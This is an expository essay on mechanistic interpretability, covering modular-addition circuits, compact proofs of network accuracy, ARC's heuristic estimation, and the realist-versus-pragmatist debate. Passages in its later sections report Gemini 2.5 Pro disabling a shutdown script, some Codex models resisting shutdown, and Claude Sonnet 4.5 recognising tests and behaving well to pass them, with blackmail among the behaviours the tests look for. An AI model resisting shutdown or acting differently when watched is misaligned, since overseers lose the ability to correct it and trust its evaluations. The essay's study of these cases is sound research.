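In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds of network use the same method, and that Clocks don't occur naturally. They studied networks that add modulo 59, pooled the units that share a frequency, and examined the input those units receive. Even in a network that Zhong's group had published as a Clock, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in that input, and the points filled a disc instead of lying on a circle.

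If the same is true of the 113 network, the multiplication in step 2 must happen in the middle layer, roughly as in He and colleagues' derivation. Nanda and colleagues' account could still be correct, because they said only that the multiplication happens in the attention heads and the middle layer together. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite that account as an example of an explanation that matches the network layer by layer, and their claim would need to be checked again.

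The virtue of simplicity could favour either method. The Clock has the tidier result, while the Pizza needs only addition at the first stage but produces a signal that fades when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Unification favours the account by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, which covers more types of network. Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the Clock and the Pizza if it means overall fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on artificial data generated by either method, the other method's formulas explain 81% of the variance.

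Clocks and Pizzas do differ on a more specific measurement, which tests whether the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong's group had found 0.85 for a Clock and 0.17 for a Pizza, and the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the same scale. That puts these networks firmly with the Clocks, which seems to contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. But the two studies covered different networks and different stages of the calculation, so both could be right about what they measured.

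Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that virtues can conflict and that researchers with different goals may weigh them differently. They rank simplicity among the most important virtues but leave open how to measure it. Their paper begins with two incompatible accounts of one network, one of them from *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), but its case studies rate general methods rather than those accounts. The method they find most promising turns an explanation into a mathematical proof about how accurate the network is, which at least allows simplicity and accuracy to be expressed as numbers.

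## Can the quality of an explanation be measured by what it proves?

If a network has few enough possible inputs, anyone can prove how accurate it is by trying them all, without understanding how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of the checking, just as someone who knows that a function is symmetric needs to check only half of its inputs.

Compact proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi find most promising, turn this idea into a measure. A researcher uses an explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain percentage of inputs right. The explanation is better if the proof is shorter, or if the guaranteed percentage is closer to the true one.

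### Proving that a network finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of these networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs ($64^4$) are few enough to check them all.

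The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Because the attention step takes a weighted average of what each number contributes, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, if the network outputs 50 on every sequence that ends in 7 and contains only 50, 31 and 7, and on every such sequence with 12 in place of 31, then it must also output 50 on the sequence 50, 31, 12, 7.

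Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of one design. Four of the 102 show the pattern:

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check up to three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check two at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
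| Check two at a time, with a cheap approximation of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were right. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that short proofs require understanding. This relation is partly built in, because a proof with fewer quantities to look up usually takes fewer operations.

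Their result about tightness is more informative. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly true for all the networks but closer to true for some than others. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for the networks that fitted this description better. Those proofs were equally long, so the difference in tightness came from how faithful the explanation was.

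The guarantees get weaker down the table because whoever writes the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 1. If nobody can rule out that they all have the same sign, the proof has to allow for a total of 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. Its attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product caused little error, but when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

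### Two accounts of networks that combine rearrangements

The method faced a harder test in a dispute about networks trained on group multiplication. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the result of doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and convert the result back. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and described a process of elimination. On their account, each unit in the hidden layer is tied to a set of rearrangements called a coset, such as all those that move object 2 to position 5. If the right answer is in the set, the unit's two inputs cancel and it stays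 inactive. Otherwise it activates and raises the scores of the answers outside the set. With enough units, every wrong answer scores lower than the right one.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had described the individual units correctly but had not fully explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the network carries out the multiplication step. Stander's group did not specify exactly how each unit responds when its inputs don't cancel, and some possible responses would make the network fail.

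In the simplest case, Wu and colleagues' own account uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each object. A rearrangement moves the points around just as it moves the objects. For inputs $x$ and $y$ and a candidate answer $z$, let $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $x$. If $z$ is the right answer, $g$ leaves everything where it is. The candidate's score is

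$$f(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} (b \cdot g b')\,\text{ReLU}\big[a \cdot (b - b')\big],$$

where $b$ and $b'$ each run over the five points, $a$ is a fixed direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If the points are one unit from the centre, $b \cdot gb'$ is 1 when $g$ moves $b'$ onto $b$, and $-1/4$ otherwise. The ReLU term is zero whenever $b = b'$. For the right answer, $g$ moves no points, so every 1 is multiplied by zero. For a wrong answer, $g$ moves some points onto others, so some of the 1s lower the score.

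The score depends on the inputs only through $g$, so if a network followed the formula exactly, one correct answer would guarantee correct answers on all 14,400 input pairs.

Wu and colleagues' account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks used one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. On this account, the set used more often needs as few as 25 hidden units, while the other needs at least 100.

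### What the guarantees settled

Wu and colleagues wrote programs called verifiers to compare explanations. A verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up's in that network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. An input counts towards the guaranteed accuracy only if the lead is larger than the possible difference. A false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but never raise it above the network's true accuracy.

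Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangement task. Checking every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The verifier for Stander's coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% in every experiment. The verifier for Wu and colleagues' own account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4%.

That average combines guarantees close to 100% for about half of the networks with guarantees of 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 55 fitted their account, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. In some of the other 45, the direction $a$ varied between units, and in others, some pairs of points were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had reported, so checking for those properties would not have shown which networks Wu and colleagues understood.

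The time saved looks modest, but it would increase with larger groups. There are 720 ways to rearrange six objects. With the same number of hidden units, checking every pair would take about 216 times as long as it does for five objects, while the proof would take about 36 times as long.

Stander's group had already tested the coset account by intervening on the network, and the results fitted it. Accuracy fell to 1% when they swapped the weights for the two inputs and to zero when they flipped the sign of one input's weights, but it stayed at 100% when they flipped the signs of both. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the network's error.

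Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole set, so these networks can't be using the coset method. The results were similar. Swapping the weights reduced accuracy to 4%, flipping one sign reduced it to zero, flipping both left it at 99.7%, and taking the absolute value reduced the error. The intervention results were therefore weak evidence for the coset account.

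Proofs are stricter because anything an explanation leaves open counts against it. In the earlier network with two redundant pathways, the circuit {A} passed the switching-off test, but it would support a guarantee for only half of the inputs. $A$ alone makes the output 1 when $X$ is 1, but when $X$ is 0, someone who knows only about $A$ can't rule out that $B$ is 1.

A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it, so the 0% result does not show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also wrote the verifier for the coset account themselves, and did not report a separate one for Chughtai and colleagues' account.

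The comparison did show that neither earlier description was complete. Wu and colleagues' account implies both groups' observations and adds what they left out. For about half of the networks, the proofs show that the account is close enough to the real weights to explain nearly all of the accuracy.

### Making proofs automatic

All these proofs required people to write a new argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests that a general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would remove the need to write each one by hand. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activity of several layers from one shared list of features.

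*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives such a recipe, which works through the network one layer at a time. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error in the description of one layer, then the error in the next is at most

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the crosscoder adds. If each of ten layers could triple a difference, an error at the start could grow 59,049 times.

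The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The guarantee for the whole model was worthless, but they got meaningful bounds for some individual layers. Much of the error came from interactions between features, so they trained the crosscoder to reduce them. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit of one layer then preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full set of features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. That makes the layer easier to describe, but it doesn't yet produce a proof about the model.

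### Estimates where proof is out of reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' study, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to estimating what fraction of the digits of π are zeros. Nobody has proved that it is one-tenth, but that is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern. ARC wants to treat networks in the same way, using a "heuristic explanation" that describes some of a network's structure and an estimate that treats everything else as unrelated until someone finds more structure.

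For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But an estimate can be wrong in either direction, so an auditor who relies on one loses the protection that a verifier provides against false explanations.

Proofs also produce two numbers, length and tightness, with no rule for trading one against the other. ARC proposes a single measure in bits, called surprise accounting. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself (roughly, how many arbitrary choices it contains) to the surprise that remains given the explanation. ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of its eight inputs.

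| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each row includes the observations above it. The last row completes the explanation, because one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other and "P or not P" is always true. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total until it is combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, so a researcher who kept only observations that helped immediately might have dropped it.

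The totals depend on which alternatives one considers possible. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit because ARC assumes that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, the same observation would have added four bits. A real network has no obvious list of alternatives.

These ideas still lack a full theory. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the general approach but leaves open whether any estimator can meet all its requirements. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

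In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical standard, which compares explanations with random sampling. Averaging a network's outputs over $N$ random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by $N$. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the mean at least as accurately in the same time. The explanation can't just contain the answer, because it has to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network.

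The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", which means it can't assume that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) points out that, if the conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The paper proves a much narrower result. Its algorithm calculates averages, variances and more complex correlations from one layer to the next, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than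 a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run.

But those networks had random weights. The method relies on that randomness, and training can create patterns that it would miss. ARC regards the result as a first step towards trained networks, where progress has been much slower. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32.

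### Large models and human readers

Even a good method for trained networks would need a precise definition of the behaviour to be explained and the inputs it covers. Gross and colleagues' proofs can cover any formally defined behaviour over any specified set of inputs. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but "gives safe medical advice" is not, and nobody has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. An ARC researcher suggests learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the network from its weights, because training may have shaped the weights to look good to people but has not done this to the outside world.

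A short explanation may also be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could, in a reasonable time, learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

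ARC writes in *Competing with sampling* that an explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". An algorithm, rather than a person, would use the explanation to estimate how often the network does something dangerous.

A person can trust a proof without following all of it. Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy with a record of running that calculation on one network's weights. A mathematician can check the argument and leave the calculation to a computer. But the mathematician then learns only that the network is accurate, and the reason may be hard to find among millions of operations.

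Length is therefore a poor measure of whether people understand a proof. Checking every input produces a very long proof that anyone can follow but that explains nothing. A much shorter proof might rely on structure that no human has a concept for. On the ontic view of explanation, the shorter proof could still explain the network, but on the epistemic view it would not explain the network to us.

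Whether that matters depends on who needs the explanation. A regulator might be satisfied with a proof that changing an applicant's sex would alter at most one loan decision in a thousand, even if nobody could follow the calculation. But an applicant who wanted to know why the bank refused her would learn almost nothing from that proof.

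## Is usefulness enough, or must an explanation describe the real mechanism?

Many interpretability researchers are now pragmatists, who judge an explanation by whether it helps with a concrete task, such as detecting deceptive answers from a model. Realists want an explanation to describe the algorithm that the network actually runs.

Realists and pragmatists disagree about the network with two redundant pathways. Realists think the claim that $A$ alone carries the input to the output is wrong regardless of its use, while pragmatists think it is good enough until someone needs to know what happens after deleting $A$.

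### The case for the real mechanism

In a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of understanding networks completely. He argues that observing behaviour often isn't enough to distinguish between the hypotheses people care about. For example, an honest model and a model that behaves well because it expects to be watched may give the same answers on every test. Gao compares the problem to debugging. A programmer can print one value at a time from a faulty program and guess at the cause, or can use a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs. The debugger tends to expose several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making.

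Gao also expects future systems to differ a lot from current ones. Someone who knows why a repair to a program works has a better idea of which changes would break it than someone who flipped settings until the program worked.

Gao rejects the complaint that such research has no measure of progress. The strictest tests he can think of give every existing method a score of zero, which leaves plenty of room to improve. He also thinks circuits are getting simpler. Wang's circuit for the name task contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's sparse models use about half a dozen channels and units for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison favours the newer work, because OpenAI trained those models to be easy to read, while Wang's group studied an existing model. Gao admits that this makes the two harder to compare,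 but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

ARC's AlgZoo gives a better idea of how far away complete understanding is. One of its networks has ten weights and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers calculated from the weights alone that it would make a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. They could also set the weights by hand so that the network made no mistakes.

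A larger network with 432 weights finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do, and used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network has 22 hidden units, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to it. In Craver's terms, they had a mechanism that could do the task, but not the one the trained network uses. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random inputs.

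A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that complete understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argues that answering a question about a model with certainty means showing that no hidden structure changes the answer, which requires accounting for all of the model's detail. If realists settle for answers that are merely more robust, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious. Gao concedes that the full goal may be unreachable but defends pursuing it because success would be very valuable.

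### The case for judging by results

Páez (2019) offers an older, philosophical version of pragmatism in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposing that researchers aim for understanding and stop requiring traditional explanations. Most philosophical theories require everything in an explanation to be true. Otherwise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects released, would still explain fire. Páez thinks nobody can meet this standard for a neural network. But people often understand things through models that are partly false, and which model helps them depends on what they already know. Unlike a physics student, who can work towards the expert's explanation, a parole officer isn't expected to learn enough computer science to do the same.

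Part of this argument is now outdated. Páez held that true explanations of single decisions were out of reach, partly because training involves randomness and partly because nobody could trace a decision to particular paths through the hidden layers. The randomness matters less than he suggests, because once training has fixed the weights, the same input normally produces the same internal activity. And researchers have since traced part of the path from a question to its answer, in experiments such as Anthropic's Texas swap. His point about audiences doesn't depend on either of these claims.

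Páez still wants people to understand how a model works, at least roughly. He argues that knowing what a system is for and how to use it is not enough to meet the field's goals. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), treating understanding as one route to a useful result, and sometimes an unnecessary one. Nanda led the study of the network that adds on a circle, one of the field's best examples of realist success, but his team has given up on reverse-engineering whole models. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

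The DeepMind team recommends starting from a long-term goal and finding a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. Success on the task should make them believe they have moved towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future systems, one group can train a model to have a secret aim and another can try to find it. The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals.

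Its own best example relied on reading a model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, without examining internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The reasoning it wrote before acting suggested a conflict between the instructions to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

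This is a causal explanation by Woodward's standard, since changing the proposed cause changed the behaviour. It doesn't describe a circuit, but a realist has no obvious reason to reject it. It may not apply to many other models, however, since Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instruction.

The DeepMind team warns that results on proxy tasks can be misleading. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark yet miss every lie that matters. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

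Critics of the pragmatic programme worry more about what it leaves out. One commenter on the DeepMind essay asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin being required to predict how their theories would change the world, and being limited to work that would be useful within ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from small steps. The essay says that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that they should check regularly whether they have found anything they can test. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects instead that methods survive under the programme because they beat a simple baseline, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

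### Can a large model have a short explanation?

Some sceptics think the realist's goal rests on a mistake about what kind of thing a large model is. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) compare models to weather systems and brains, where many weak interactions produce patterns that can't be found in any single part. Meteorologists don't follow each molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability should likewise begin with large-scale patterns of activity, an approach known as representation engineering, and examine smaller parts only where necessary.

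Their most interesting argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a billionth of that size. If a paragraph really captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller equivalent, and nobody would have needed the large one. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

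This reasoning is correct for the adding network. Its explanation is short, and a single line of ordinary code does the same job as its 220,000 weights. The argument also shows that no paragraph can replace a whole language model, but it leaves open whether a paragraph could correctly explain one behaviour or one answer, which is usually what people ask about. A chatbot's weights have to store facts about thousands of cities, but only a few of those facts help explain why it said "Austin".

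The sceptics have a stronger case against partial explanations. A summary keeps the common pattern and drops the exceptions, and accidents often happen in exceptional cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT in which one neuron seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but responded to an entirely different type when the researchers tried another collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled a single task. Those parts worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

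Christopher Potts, who studies language models at Stanford, answers several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Like Kästner and Crook, he thinks networks should be easier to study than living things, and he points out that biologists haven't given up. If current methods are inadequate, he would look for better ones. He also argues that the work has produced results. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of visualising a network's internals to find a better image classifier, and later studies of attention led to several improvements in how language models process text.

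Potts defines interpretability broadly, including informal analysis by engineers trying to make a model work. By that definition the field is almost bound to be useful, so his examples give little support to the ambitious programme in particular. He acknowledged in August 2025 that he still had no success story for safety. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI corrected it through training and a new system prompt, and as far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit for flattery.

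Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing for now. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects those tests to break down as models and their uses become more demanding.

### When does a simplification mislead?

Realists and pragmatists both use explanations that leave things out, so both need a way to tell harmless omissions from harmful ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". A bank could replace its black box with a simple surrogate model that agreed with it on every case, but a surrogate that disagrees on some cases misdescribes the black box there. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would use transparent models instead of black boxes.

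This is a serious problem for surrogates presented as describing a whole model. It matters less for a counterfactual explanation, which someone can check by running the model. But an accurate explanation can still mislead, as John-Mathews's counterfactual showed.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, answers the objection that post-hoc explanations are false by comparing post-hoc methods to the idealised models used in science. His example is LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one case with a weighted sum. Physicists similarly explain the behaviour of gases by pretending that the particles never interact.

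But some idealisations are bad. Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) gives an example from the Netherlands, where the national health institute modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. It later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms.

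Sullivan uses a criterion from the philosopher Michael Strevens to explain why the gas law is acceptable and the nitrogen model is not. Strevens allows an explanation to distort only the things that make no difference to what it explains. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions between particles that the gas law leaves out hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can check this by adding the interactions back in, one correction at a time, and seeing that each correction is tiny. But people were using the nitrogen model to decide who should cut their emissions, and its distance limit on road pollution did affect the answer.

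Sullivan turns the idea into tests for explanations of AI models. Let $b$ be the black box and $e$ the explanation. One test requires the two to agree on every input:

$$e(x) = b(x) \quad \text{for all } x .$$

Another looks at a single decision. If $X$ is the full set of inputs, then removing any group of inputs $Y$ that the explanation calls irrelevant should leave the decision unchanged:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X).$$

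A looser version of either test requires it to hold only with some minimum probability.

Popular methods don't do well. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method reached nearly 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important input. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly ran the removal test. The test also requires deciding what "removing" an input means, since most models need some value in its place.

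The sexist points table from the loan experiment, which gave men two points more than women, shows why the choice of test matters. The bank would have refused a woman with 201 points even if she had been a man, so an explanation of her refusal that left out sex would pass the removal test. But two more points would take a woman with 209 past the bank's threshold of 210. Leaving out sex is therefore harmless when explaining the first woman's refusal, but badly misleading when describing the bank's policy.

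Readers also need to know where a simplification stops working. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and use a different equation there. Sullivan notes that members of the public who receive an explanation of a model's decision usually don't know where that explanation fails. A bar chart of Shapley values, for example, doesn't show the cases in which it would be wrong.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes a standard called "bounded factivity", which means truth within limits that the researcher states and tests. Oh is mainly interested in science. If an attribution suggests that a certain protein matters in a disease, biologists can check, and the attribution is useful if they learn something. Oh draws a comparison with human experts, who often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately.

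The comparison supports less than Oh wants. People trust an expert because of a record of good decisions, but that record is a reason to rely on the expert's judgement, not on the expert's explanation of it. Similarly, a successful laboratory test confirms the hypothesis about the protein, but the attribution could still have been wrong about the model and led to a true hypothesis by luck. That would matter to anyone auditing the model, though not to the biologist.

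Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random attribution. Given Bilodeau and colleagues' findings, this would rule out Shapley values and Integrated Gradients for many of the tasks people use them for.

### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with fewer active features. The researchers now think they learned little from this, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what a small improvement meant. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on specific tasks and compared them with simpler methods.

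| Job | Result for sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful intent in users' requests | Worse than a simple baseline |
| Classifying text unlike the training examples | Mostly failed to show the expected advantage |
| Removing particular knowledge from a model | Poor |
| Detecting personal information | Better overall, but worse on English text alone |
| Finding things in a model that nobody was looking for | Several successes, including a hidden goal |

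DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders as a result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends keeping autoencoders for exploration. If researchers already know what they are looking for, it advises them to collect examples and study those directly.

Steering shows how easily a usefulness test can mislead. AxBench found that autoencoders steered language models worse than simpler methods did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used a different procedure to label the autoencoders' features, and they then did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute. So part of the earlier failure came from the labels, which had led anyone looking for a feature for, say, formal writing to the wrong one. The new result doesn't show that autoencoders beat prompting, which takes almost no effort.

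A steering comparison also has to hold the strength of the intervention fixed. A strong intervention on a model's activity changes its behaviour a lot and may also turn its text into nonsense, so a method can look better just because someone applied it more strongly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) addresses this by comparing methods at settings that shift the model's outputs by the same overall amount.

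Exploration is harder to test fairly, because the researcher doesn't know beforehand what counts as success. Two researchers working with the DeepMind team came across features that seemed to be active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Changing those features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The DeepMind team points out that one could find many ways to disrupt a model's "I don't know", so the effect alone would prove little. They found it more convincing because the researchers had found the features without using any information about whether the model refused to answer.

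### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Potts expected behavioural tests to break down, and within months they did, when Anthropic was assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

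Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition from inside. The best method was a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts. In simplified form, they recorded the model's activity $h$ on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that didn't, took the difference, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model worked:

$$v = h(\text{test}) - h(\text{no test}), \qquad h' = h - \alpha v .$$

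The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

For pragmatists, this is close to an ideal case. The behavioural tests had stopped measuring what they were meant to measure. Researchers partly repaired them by working on the model's internals, without needing a full account of how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders, which realists had hoped would supply cleaner concepts, did no better than the vector derived from two prompts.

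The 8% supports the conclusion only if the vector did what its name suggests. If $v$ also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have *created* bad behaviour that the model would never otherwise have shown. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's group also found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. So the change in behaviour depended on which vector the researchers chose, and the model's silence about tests was not enough to show that it had stopped recognising them.

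Subtracting arbitrary vectors of the same size would be a useful control, as random networks are for probes. If this made the model misbehave 7% of the time, the 8% rate would be almost no evidence about test recognition, because any disturbance of that size would have roughly the same effect. If arbitrary vectors left the rate near zero, the explanation would be much more credible, though $v$ might still carry an unwanted concept. To rule that out, researchers would want to check whether the model misbehaves without steering in a realistic situation that it doesn't take for a test.

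Anthropic carried out the audit on its own model, and DeepMind's researchers describe the result but don't report replicating it. Outsiders can check the method more easily than the result. Hua and colleagues trained an open model to act differently when it recognises a test, so anyone can check whether a steering vector recovers the behaviour the model shows the rest of the time. Success there would make the technique more credible, but it couldn't confirm the figure for Sonnet 4.5.

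DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro relied instead on transcripts from the model's training. Researchers found some signs that the model recognised tests, along with odd outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". The safety report discussed these findings briefly. If the company releases a transcript, outsiders can judge it more easily than a vector, but it shows only what the model wrote.

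Pragmatists still face causal questions. A company that uses an 8% figure to decide whether to release a model is assuming that the intervention removed one thing and changed nothing else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) credits the pragmatists with avoiding scores that provide little information about a model's structure, but argues that researchers still have to match each claim to the evidence.

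### What a theory of deep learning would add

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have little idea what to expect inside a model before they look. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that this is starting to change. They propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that would use the data, the network's design and the training procedure to predict what training does. Like LeCun, they discuss steam engines, but they use the example to argue that a theory does eventually emerge.

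They start from the fact that nothing about training is hidden. Researchers know the rule that updates the weights and can record every weight at every step. In their view the obstacle is complexity, not secrecy, and they collect five kinds of evidence that the complexity is manageable:

- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Training becomes easier to describe in certain limits, such as when layers are infinitely wide.
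- Simple laws predict some overall quantities, such as how error falls as models grow.
- Researchers can account for the effect of some training settings, and so carry good settings over from small models to large ones.
- Different networks often develop similar behaviour and similar internal representations.

The simplest solvable case shows what such results look like. Suppose that a network just multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and that the correct multiplier is $s$. If the weights start out small and equal, and $u$ is their product, then training by small steps makes $u$ grow at the rate

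$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

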